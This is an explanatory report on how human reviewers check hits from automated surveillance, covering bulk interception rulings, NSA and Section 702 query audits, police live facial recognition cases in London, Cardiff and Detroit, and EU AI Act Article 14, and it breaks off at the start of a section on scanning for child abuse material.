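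The CNCTR's best evidence probably comes from what agencies do after they identify someone. An agency that takes the person seriously will normally ask to watch them more closely, and that request also goes to the CNCTR. The CNCTR can therefore look back at the last 50 people it allowed an agency to identify and count how many the agency went on to pursue. The count would be imperfect, because an agency may drop a case for lack of staff, and a request for a phone tap does not prove that the suspicion was right. But it is better feedback than many passenger information units receive, and it does not depend on how relevant the agency says the hits were. If the agency pursued almost none of them, the CNCTR could oppose the next renewal.

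That work takes time, and the CNCTR's president told Jourda that the commission was already at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse. Its other work has been growing too. The number of opinions it gave on a single technique, which can involve bugging a phone or computer, rose from 2,418 in 2020 to 5,715 in 2024 (French Sénat, 2026).

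## Analysts and bulk interception in Britain, Sweden and the United States

Under the French procedure, an agency cannot learn a name until outsiders have reviewed the hit. In Britain, Sweden and the United States, the agencies' own analysts examine intercepted communications, and they often see the content as well as the names. Review can leave an airline passenger unaffected, but it intrudes on someone who wrote a private email, because the reviewer checks the hit by reading the email.

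### From the cable to the analyst's screen

Bulk interception means tapping the cables that carry phone and internet traffic and searching that traffic for the small part of interest to an intelligence agency. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that brought the practice to public attention. Campaigners, journalists and charities then took Britain to court. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights used a 2015 parliamentary report to describe how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, filtered the traffic.

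GCHQ ran two systems on a small share of the roughly 100,000 channels, or "bearers", that make up the global internet. One used simple selectors, search terms such as a known target's email address. The software compared passing traffic with a list of selectors, kept the matches and discarded the rest. Analysts then sorted the matches by likely value and opened only a very small proportion. GCHQ did not have enough staff to read them all.

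The other system covered even fewer bearers and could find material without a known address. Its software first discarded the material least likely to be useful, then ran complex queries, which combine several criteria. A hypothetical query might look for messages in a particular language, sent from a particular region with a particular encryption tool. The results formed an index, and analysts could open only the items on it.

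The two kinds of hit raise different doubts, as watchlist matches and pattern matches do for airline passengers. If a message matches an email address, the analyst has to find out whether the target still uses that address and whether the message matters. A message that matches a complex query may come from somebody the agency has never heard of, and the analyst may have to read it to judge its relevance.

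### An intrusion that grows in stages

The European Court of Human Rights decided the British case and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) on 25 May 2021. The Swedish applicant was a foundation that feared Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, might intercept its calls and emails. A smaller panel of the Court had unanimously found no violation in 2018, according to the legal research site Lexploria. The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, disagreed by 15 votes to 2, as it announced in *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021).

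In both judgments, the Grand Chamber divided bulk interception into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and initially keeps them.
2. Software applies selectors to them.
3. Analysts examine what the software has selected.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and may share them with other states.

Sweden argued that nothing before the third stage interfered with anyone's privacy, and that analysts were very unlikely to examine the foundation's messages. The European Court of Human Rights instead treated interception as a gradual process in which the right to privacy applies from the beginning but the interference becomes more serious over time. People need the strongest safeguards when an analyst examines the content of their messages.

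The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises one effect of this reasoning. In 2018 the smaller panel had treated access to the data as a separate interference, but the Grand Chamber treated it as one point on a scale of increasing interference. If opening a message is a separate interference, the state arguably has to justify it separately. The Grand Chamber's approach makes it easier for a court to judge the system as a whole and let strong safeguards at one stage make up for weaker ones at another. The Court required end-to-end safeguards and found both countries' rules inadequate.

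Britain's main failings came before any analyst opened a message. A government minister authorised the warrants without independent approval. Warrant applications did not have to state the categories of selectors that the agency would use. Analysts could also use selectors linked to a particular person without prior approval from anyone else in the agency.

Sweden already had a court that authorised interception in advance, and the failings were in later stages of the process. The law did not clearly require the FRA to destroy intercepted material that contained no personal data, or to consider people's privacy when it decided whether to share intelligence abroad. The inspectorate that handled complaints also supervised the FRA, so it could be assessing work in which it had been involved. People who complained did not receive a reasoned decision.

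The Court did not forbid bulk interception in either case. Even before these judgments, *Effective Oversight of Large-scale Surveillance Activities*, by Murray, Fussey and colleagues, had pointed out that once bulk interception is accepted in principle, judges must examine how effective the oversight is when deciding whether the surveillance is necessary. A state therefore has to show both that its analysts do useful work and that somebody can catch them when they go wrong.

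### The reviewer as reader

Suppose an agency intercepts messages to a phone number that an arms dealer once used, but the phone company has since given the number to a florist. The software cannot detect the mistake. An analyst who reads three messages about wedding flowers will realise it and can remove the selector. Human review is meant to catch such errors, but the analyst has now read messages between the florist and three customers. If no analyst had opened them, these people would have been spared that intrusion, but the agency would have kept intercepting the florist's messages.

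Reviewers can reduce the problem by looking at metadata before content, but they may miss important messages. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 selected messages matter, analysts who read them all expose 900 irrelevant ones. If they instead use metadata to choose 200 to read, and 80 of those matter, they expose only 120 irrelevant messages but miss 20 important ones. Which approach is more proportionate depends on how serious those 20 are, which nobody knows in advance.

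Practitioners disagree about how much the human reader adds to the intrusion. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Janjeva and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 14 people from British agencies, police forces and the legal profession outside government. One government lawyer accepted that selection by a machine invades privacy, but considered it important that no human is conscious of the material in the initial stages. A police lawyer thought that a computer should not do anything a human would not be allowed to do, but that using a computer for a permitted search might "perhaps" be less intrusive. The sample was small and consisted largely of practitioners, so it is better evidence of how agencies see the issue than of how the public does.

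The opposite view, which the study takes from earlier research, is that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, whether a person or an algorithm does the processing. This view has considerable merit, because software can continuously compare everyone's contacts, a task for which no agency could employ enough people. Murray and colleagues note that such analysis can uncover networks and build detailed profiles of individuals. Some of the participants' colleagues in the field also dispute the idea that metadata is harmless, since combining it can reveal as much as reading the messages. In the French case, the EU Court of Justice similarly treated automated analysis as a particularly serious interference.

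Still, it seems to matter whether a human analyst reads the messages, because an analyst can recognise a neighbour, remember an affair or pass on a secret. Software and analysts seem to cause different harms to different groups. The automated search affects everyone whose traffic passes through it, while reading affects far fewer people but each of them more severely.

Janjeva and colleagues turned these disagreements into questions that an agency should ask before it uses an automated tool. Several concern human inspection. When does a person look at the results, and after how many automated filters? Can that person understand the results? Does one automated step feed another before anyone has looked? Is there an upper limit on how much material people can inspect, and are there enough people to inspect it?

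According to the study, people also usually have to inspect more results when an algorithm is less certain. An agency that relies on human review to make up for a weak tool therefore exposes more private material to its staff. Urgency can have the same effect. Earlier research by the same centre found that intelligence analysts regard a missed threat as the most serious error and tolerate more false positives when time is short or the stakes are high.

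### Written reasons in Britain

British analysts must justify their access in writing before they open intercepted material. The government disclosed during earlier proceedings in the British case that the agencies' internal rules required a record of why access was necessary. The interception code of the time also required the record to explain why access was proportionate, and to mention any likely intrusion on other people's privacy and any steps to limit it. As far as possible, the agencies' systems were to block access until the record existed.

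A GCHQ analyst has to give a reason before seeing the message. This is useful because an analyst who writes after the review, as passenger data analysts typically do, can easily make the result look inevitable. But the GCHQ analyst also knows less at that point, so the reason may do little more than restate why the software selected the item.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has since replaced the law the Court examined. It requires the selection of material for examination to be necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". Janjeva and colleagues read this as a continuing duty that applies whenever someone selects stored material, by hand or with software. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, an independent oversight body, now approves bulk warrants, which addresses the first of the British failings. Its inspectors also read samples of the reasons analysts record.

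An inspector can tell whether a reason is specific. "Counter-terrorism" would fit thousands of messages, while "this number called the suspect twice on the day of the purchase" can be checked against the file. The judgement about proportionality is harder to grade. Janjeva and colleagues cite research in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to influence whether they considered an action proportionate, so two inspectors could reasonably mark the same record differently.

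An inspector can judge whether the analyst's reason was good only by comparing it with what the analyst found. That may mean opening the message again, which exposes it to another reader. An inspector who checks only the written reasons avoids this intrusion but may approve a bad reason because it is well written.

Sampling analysts' reasons also reveals little about what happens to the data afterwards. An analyst can write a sound reason for opening a message that the agency should already have deleted. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, ruled in a case about the handling of data by MI5, the domestic security service. It criticised the practice of describing unlawful failures as a "high legal risk".

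### The American alert list

In the United States, the NSA was once under a strict rule that an official had to make a finding before it could search bulk phone records, but its software bypassed the rule. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises intelligence surveillance largely in secret, ordered phone companies to give the NSA their customers' call records in bulk. The records contained numbers, times and durations but no conversations. The NSA could search them only with an identifier, usually a phone number, that an authorised NSA official had approved. To approve it, the official needed a reasonable suspicion, based on facts that could be stated, that the identifier was linked to particular terrorist groups.

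Every day, however, NSA software compared the incoming records with an "alert list" and notified analysts of any match. Government filings declassified in 2013 show that the list contained 17,835 identifiers on 15 January 2009. Officials had made the required finding for only 1,935 of them, or about 11%, but the software searched Americans' call records for all of them.

The NSA explained that it had understood the rule to cover only searches of its archive, not comparisons with newly arrived records. When an unapproved identifier produced an alert, an analyst was supposed to assess the grounds for suspicion before searching the archive for that number's contacts. For most of the list, this check therefore came only after a hit, not before the comparison with new records. The agency had also wrongly told the court that the list contained only approved identifiers.

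Judge Reggie Walton rejected the explanation. The NSA had already shut down the alert process in January, and on 2 March 2009 Walton ordered the agency to get the court's approval for each identifier before searching the records. It could search without approval only to protect against an imminent threat to life. The phone companies had to keep supplying the records. In September, after the NSA had reviewed its systems and reported the results, the court let the agency's own officials approve identifiers again.

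Nothing in the software stopped an identifier from joining the list without approval, so even perfect assessment of the 1,935 approved identifiers would have made no difference to the others. The court could not discover this from the NSA's inaccurate descriptions, and it took about two and a half years to learn how the list worked.

### Searches for Americans under Section 702

A similar problem has reappeared in a larger programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Enacted in 2008, Section 702 let agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual court order for each target. The government estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The surveillance court reviews the general procedures once a year.

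Agencies choose targets by selectors, store what they collect and search it later. Each later search is called a query. Section 702 bars agencies from targeting Americans, but when Americans write to a target, their messages enter the database, and an analyst can search for those Americans by name, phone number or email address. In general, a query must be reasonably likely to return useful intelligence. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates crime as well as foreign threats, has stricter rules than the other agencies.

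Those rules followed a series of abuses. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a brief by an organisation that campaigns for tighter limits, lists searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A law of April 2024 requires FBI staff to record why they are searching for an American and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches solely for evidence of crime, except when life is in danger or the search is for litigation.

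The audits suggest that staff mostly follow the standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) compares the error rates from several rounds of Justice Department reviews.

| Court opinion | Audited FBI queries that failed the standard |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.8% |
| April 2024 | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 0.9% (171 of 19,364) |

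Failure rates differ widely between offices, which the average does not show. One review in the latest round found 46 failures in 396 queries, or 11.6%. It covered 2% of the queries but more than a quarter of the failures. An auditor who sampled only the other offices would have seen very little cause for concern.

The number of searches for Americans has fallen too. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives FBI figures of 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But these figures leave out some searches because an FBI tool did not treat them as queries. The tool listed people who had been in contact with a target, and let users pick one and read that person's communications. To the user, this probably looked like sorting results already on the screen. The Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that each selection ran a new query, with the chosen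 person's account as the search term.

The department lacked the historical data to determine whether those queries met the standard, and the FBI switched the tool off. According to the Brennan Center, staff had not recorded reasons for these searches or obtained approval, and nobody had audited them. The center therefore argues that the fall in queries and the improvement in compliance cannot be accepted as reported. It is right, because the audits cover only queries that went through the official process and there is no comparable measure for the rest, although this does not show that the unrecorded searches were abusive.

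The court's opinion describes two other cases in which automation interfered with a human check. An FBI system automatically marked some intercepted items, such as those that appeared empty. The software that deletes old data could treat any marking as a sign that a person had reviewed the item, and so allow the FBI to keep it for longer than the usual five years. The FBI could not tell afterwards which markings were automatic. The judge thought that the empty-item markings had probably done little harm, since they involved little data.

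The other case resembles the alert list in that the NSA again relied on a decision somebody had made for a different purpose. An NSA system searched Section 702 data with identifiers that the agency was already using for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, without confirming that each search met the Section 702 standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does. The government argued that its policies kept the searches within the narrower definition in practice, and warned that suspending them would significantly damage the NSA's work. Unlike in 2009, the court knew about the system and was asking questions about it.

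The court approved the programme for another year in March 2025 and again in March 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge raised concerns in the latest ruling about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times reported that the judge told the agencies to redesign the tools because narrowing the results to one American's messages amounts to a query about that person. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed that account.

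### The law lapses while the surveillance continues

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that in late November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms.

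Their main demand is a warrant before an agency searches for an American's communications. The agencies reply that this would slow urgent investigations and prevent analysts from following hunches. A federal judge in New York has already ruled that some searches needed a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines the case. The judge reasoned that the state must separately justify a later search of lawfully collected messages, which is close to the approach the Grand Chamber in Strasbourg gave up.

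Requiring a warrant would give the decision to someone outside the agency, but it would not protect foreigners, whose messages the programme is meant to collect. It would also depend on the software detecting when a user is making a query. FBI staff who believed they were only sorting a list did not ask a supervisor, and they would not have applied for a warrant either.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the present orders expire. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That is a far stronger check before collection, but a court could hardly process hundreds of thousands of applications a year, and many current targets might not meet the test.

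### Before, during and after

The three countries combine checks at different points, and each kind of check has its own blind spot.

| Check | Does the checker read private messages? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection: someone approves a warrant, selector or query | Usually not | Searches that software runs without approval |
| At the hit: an analyst opens or rejects it | Often | Hits that another automated system uses first |
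| Afterwards: auditors examine a sample or every record | Sometimes | Searches that left no record |

Only a check before selection can prevent the intrusion altogether, and it involves the least loss of privacy. But the person deciding has to predict what a search will find. A judge who approves broad categories of selectors knows even less about the individual messages than the analyst who will open them. Approving each identifier gives more control, but with several hundred thousand targets, it would probably become a formality unless the agency searched for fewer people.

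The analyst who examines a hit knows that message best but sees the least of the system. An analyst can tell from the florist's messages that the selector is bad, but no single message could have shown an NSA analyst that officials had never approved 89% of the alert list. Analysts also can't easily limit the intrusion caused by their own reading, because they have to read a message to decide whether they should.

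Auditors can see such patterns without reading anyone's messages. In 2009 they would only have needed to count the identifiers on the alert list that were not on the approved list.

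## Facial recognition by police

An officer who receives a live facial recognition alert has only until the person walks away to decide whether to stop them, whereas an intelligence analyst can return to a doubtful hit the next day.

### How a live alert arises

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a judgment on police cameras in Cardiff, describes how facial recognition works. Before a deployment, the police compile a watchlist of photographs, and software turns each face into a set of numbers. As a camera films the street, the software finds each face in the picture, converts it in the same way and compares it with every face on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher when the two images are more likely to show the same person. If the score reaches a threshold, the software raises an alert, and an officer has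 a few seconds to compare the two images.

The police can choose the threshold, though the manufacturer usually suggests one. If they set it low, the software finds more wanted people but also produces more alerts on strangers who look like them, and an officer has to check each alert. A higher threshold leaves officers less to check, but the software misses more wanted people, and review cannot find them because officers only check alerts.

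A longer watchlist also gives officers more work, since every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone on the list. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's software at a threshold of 0.6. Holgate and Farbey report one false alert for every 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one for every 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000. If 60,000 people passed the cameras in a day, officers would have about ten false alerts to deal with using the longer list and one using the shorter list.

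The Met kept the threshold at 0.6 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for part of July and has used 0.64 since 25 July. From 11 September to the end of 2024, its cameras produced 453 alerts, none of them false. The higher threshold probably helped, although other things may have changed too.

### Forty-two alerts in London

The Met's early trials went much worse. For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019), of the University of Essex, attended six of the ten trials and followed alerts from the control room to the street. 42 alerts were eligible for their analysis.

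| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers compared the images and rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who turned out to be someone else | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was on the watchlist | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Davies (2019) reported that 81% of flagged suspects were innocent. That figure counts every alert except the eight confirmed ones as a mistake. This slightly overstates what was established, because nobody identified the four people lost in the crowd or checked the identities of the 16 whom officers left alone.

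If all 16 rejected matches in the table were wrong, officers caught about half of the false alerts (16 of 30 to 34, depending on how many of the four missing people were correctly matched). They accepted at least 14 other false alerts, and nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong person. Fussey and Murray observed a presumption in favour of intervening, and officers on the street sometimes acted before their colleagues had finished assessing the match.

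The Met preferred to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. That rate measures how likely the software is to flag a passer-by wrongly, but it is almost no use to an officer deciding whether to believe an alert.

### The Met's figures since then

The system now makes far fewer mistakes. More than three million people passed the cameras in 2025, and there were 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. By April 2026 the cameras had led to more than 2,100 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year from September 2024. Of the roughly 1,400 people arrested up to October 2025, more than 1,000 had been charged or cautioned.

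The South East Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is based on only eight alerts, so the trend is less smooth than it looks from these two percentages, but the false alert rate did improve.

There is little sign that the officers' review has also improved. Of the 12 people falsely flagged between January and 10 October 2025, officers approached eight and had no contact with four, so they screened out only a third of the false alerts. Twelve cases are too few to show that officers have become worse at this since the trials, but they suggest that London's low number of mistaken stops is due more to the software and its settings than to the officers checking the alerts.

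In Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR*, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, emphasised that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. So many of these reviews end in a conversation partly because of the force's policy, which says that an alert must not lead to one automatically but that "the general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person. Officers also have little reason to doubt an alert, since at the 2025 rate about one in 180 would be false, and many officers may never see a false one.

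The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black. Chance is not a very good explanation, even though ten is a small number. If 40% of passers-by had been Black and everyone had been equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen only about once in 80 such years. The software might be less accurate for Black faces, although Holgate and Farbey record that the laboratory's tests found no statistically significant difference. The watchlists might also contain many Black people, so that Black passers-by were more likely to resemble someone on them. In either case, an officer comparing one pair of photographs could not see the pattern.

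Results also depend heavily on where police put the cameras and whom they are looking for. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police fixed cameras to lampposts and similar structures and made 173 arrests as more than 470,000 people passed, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). A perfect reviewer at the stations would have spared one person a stop, but the search would still have had no results to justify it.

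The Met planned to bring fixed cameras to the West End by the end of 2026. In November it also began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can identify people on the spot with their mobile devices, according to Privacy International (2026). An officer using a phone chooses whom to scan, and so may already suspect the person before there is a match. If the same officer also reviews the match, they will already have a reason to believe it.

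### Why review did not save the Welsh system

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said police cameras had captured his image twice in Cardiff, first in a shopping street in December 2017 and then at a defence exhibition in March 2018. His Court of Appeal case concerned South Wales Police, which was trialling facial recognition. The force's procedure required two people, at least one a police officer, to decide to act on a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The lower court had called this an important failsafe.

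The Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled the deployments unlawful in August 2020. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category on the list covered people "where intelligence is required", which could have meant anyone who interested the police. On locations, the force's documents recorded only that it had used the cameras at all kinds of events.

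Careful review could not make up for these gaps, because an operator who compares two photographs can find out whether the passer-by is the person on the watchlist, but not whether that person should be on it or why the camera is in that street. The national code on surveillance cameras already required human intervention before any adverse decision, and the judges still found the legal framework insufficient.

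The judges also found that the force had breached its duty to consider equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They gave three reasons why the human failsafe did not satisfy that duty. The duty concerns how an authority prepares a policy, whatever the outcome in individual cases. People also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries about eyewitness evidence. Finally, checking individual matches would not show the force whether the software was biased.

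One of the force's officers had examined 290 alerts, of which 82 were right and 208 wrong. The alerts were wrong for 66% of the men flagged and 82% of the women. Many of the false alerts on women came from two people on the watchlist whose faces were so generic that the software kept matching them to women in the crowd. About 98% of the people flagged were white, in both the correct and the false alerts, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

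The judges rejected that conclusion because he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. About three of the 208 people wrongly flagged were not white. If 1.5% of all passers-by were not white, the software treated the groups much alike. If the share was only 0.5%, the software wrongly flagged people who were not white about three times as often as others. The force could not tell which because the system immediately deleted the data of everyone it did not match. The deletion protects privacy, and the judges considered it crucial, but it also means someone must test for bias separately. The manufacturer would not disclose the details of its training data, and the judges held that this commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its duty.

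Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and said it did not carry more weight because other passers-by were affected in the same way, since the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". However, they were assessing two deployments, and accepted that a court might have to consider everyone affected if somebody challenged a general policy. The cameras produced ten possible matches during the deployment in the shopping street. Two were wrong, and officers did not intervene in one of those cases.

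### Thompson's challenge

The Met had far more written rules. Shaun Thompson, whom it had mistaken for his brother, challenged them in court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The group says in *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* that officers held Thompson for almost 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents. The Met rewrote its policy after he sued, and the case continued against the new version.

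The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. In the judges' view, the new policy settled the two questions that South Wales Police had left open. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the Met may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Each of these three uses has its own rules about who may go on the watchlist, and senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate.

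The claimants replied that these rules still let the police use the cameras almost anywhere. To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. A hexagon can qualify if it is in the top quarter of its policing area for crime, or for the rate at which crime is rising. The police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The judges refused to admit evidence from the claimants' mathematical expert on how much of London this covers. They were deciding whether the rules limited officers' discretion, and a rule can do that even if it allows cameras in many places.

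The ruling did not decide proportionality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says several questions went unanswered because the claimants framed their case narrowly. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* notes that the judges also declined to consider hypothetical future uses. According to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo announced an appeal that will seek to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases.

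Britain has no statute specifically on facial recognition. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a legal framework for the technology, including who should authorise and oversee its use. Six months later, SC Media reports, campaigners were still asking the Met to suspend its cameras until Parliament had legislated. For now, each police force largely decides what an officer must do with an alert, and can change those rules without a vote in Parliament.

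### A search after the crime in Detroit

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to identify someone in a photograph or video. Reviewers then have much more time, because nobody is walking away. But they cannot ask the suspect who he or she is, and the software may search millions of photographs instead of a few thousand. It typically returns a ranked list of the most similar faces. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, the list will contain only innocent people, some of whom may look very much like the culprit.

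In October 2018 a thief stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. An image examiner at the Michigan State Police later ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software and chose an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams from the results. The still was dark and blurred, and the thief was wearing a cap. The examiner's report warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit police then showed a line-up including the photograph to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

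| Person who checked | What they had to go on |
|---|---|
| State police examiner | The still and the software's list of similar faces |
| Detroit detective | The examiner's report and the shop's video |
| Security contractor | The same video and a line-up of six photographs; had not been in the shop during the theft |
| Officers who questioned Williams | The still, with Williams in front of them |

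When Williams held the still next to his own face, the mistake was obvious. The people who made the earlier checks had months rather than seconds, but they failed because they all depended on the same poor video. The software had already searched for someone who resembled the man in that video. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same video, so in the line-up she repeated the software's comparison with five alternatives. The line-up was therefore not independent evidence, although it looked like it.

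Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change in its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result. They also may not put someone in a photo line-up after such a result unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Officers receive training on the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The police also had to audit the cases since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

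The ban on going straight to a line-up matters most. The examiner had already warned detectives that a match was not enough, but they looked for confirmation in a line-up, which was likely to provide it whether or not Williams was guilty. Evidence of whether his phone was near the shop, for example, could have supported or contradicted the match because it did not come from the video.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

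The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed general rules on human review of AI systems, though it does not apply to police in London or Detroit. The Act classes remote facial recognition systems as high-risk, and Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The safeguards must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Developers can build these safeguards into the system or specify what its users must do.

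The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. A training session or an on-screen warning could arguably satisfy this requirement, but an officer can know about the bias and still follow the machine. Article 26 therefore also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

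Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for identification by face or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply when someone proves their own identity, for example by unlocking a phone.

Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person requirement only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself because a second check would take too long, but a national parliament can exempt it by law. The people most likely to suffer from a false match could then lose the protection.

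The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If a police force uses the same cameras to look for robbers, the Act applies to that use.

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the date to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities were already using by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change in their design brings them under the rules earlier. A separate ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025. It has exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Use under these exceptions generally requires prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

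### Does a second reviewer help?

The Act does not define "separately". Its preamble allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also suggests that an automatic record of the two checks could be enough. A second officer might therefore open a match that a colleague has already marked as correct and confirm it after a glance, and the record would still show two checks. The better reading is that each person must actually examine the match, but the text does not clearly require the second to do so without knowing the first one's answer.

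We can work out how much this matters from the hypothetical search of 10 million people described earlier. The lax reviewer in that search confirmed 81 true hits and 3,000 false ones. A second reviewer, equally lax when working alone, could then check those confirmed hits.

| Second reviewer | True hits left | False hits left |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without knowing the first answer, and makes unrelated mistakes | 73 | 900 |
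| Knows the first answer, and rejects half as often as a result | 77 | 1,950 |
| Knows the first answer, and always agrees | 81 | 3,000 |

In the first row, adding a second reviewer removes most of the remaining false hits but loses eight more targets. In the last row, it doubles the review work and changes nothing. The result there may be worse than with one reviewer, because the first can relax, believing a colleague will catch any mistakes, and a court may give more weight to a match that two officers have signed.

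Even that row is optimistic, because it assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. When two faces look very alike, people who compare the same photographs separately will tend to make the same error. Hiding the first reviewer's answer stops the second from deferring to it, but both still rely on the same photographs, which may be blurred or lack the features needed to tell the faces apart.

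A second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's decision can still check it independently by using different evidence. In South Wales, the officer on the street knew that the operator had accepted the match, but could also see the person's height and build and ask for a name. In the London trials, officers mistakenly stopped 14 people after accepting the matches on screen, and identity checks exposed all 14 mistakes. Those checks worked better than another look at the photographs could have, but they required the 14 people to prove who they were.

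## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

A Google moderator who opens a photograph of a naked child must usually decide from the photograph alone whether to report the person who took it, whereas an officer who doubts a face match can ask the passer-by for a name.

Private companies run these searches. American law requires them to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. Many of the largest companies look anyway, so the police receive hits from searches that the state didn't order. The companies' servers cannot search end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them.

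### Fingerprints, classifiers and conversations

The simplest technique is to search for images already identified as abuse. Software turns each file into a hash, a string of characters that identifies it, and compares it with a list of hashes of known images. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone shrinks or compresses a picture. These catch more copies but can occasionally match two different images.

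Most of the human judgement here comes before the search. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit organisation, receives the companies' reports and supplies many of those companies with hashes. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the shared list. A moderator who receives a match then only has to check that the file is what the list describes. But if an entry is wrong, every copy of that file produces the same wrong hit.

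A list can't contain new images, so some companies also use classifiers, programs trained on examples to estimate whether an unknown picture shows abuse. Other software searches text for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sex.

| Technique | What the reviewer has to decide | What the reviewer has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known images | Whether the file is the listed image | One file |
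| Classifying unknown images | How old the person is, whether the picture is sexual and sometimes why someone took it | The file, and perhaps others from the account |
| Detecting grooming | Who is writing, how old they are and what the adult wants | Part of a private conversation |

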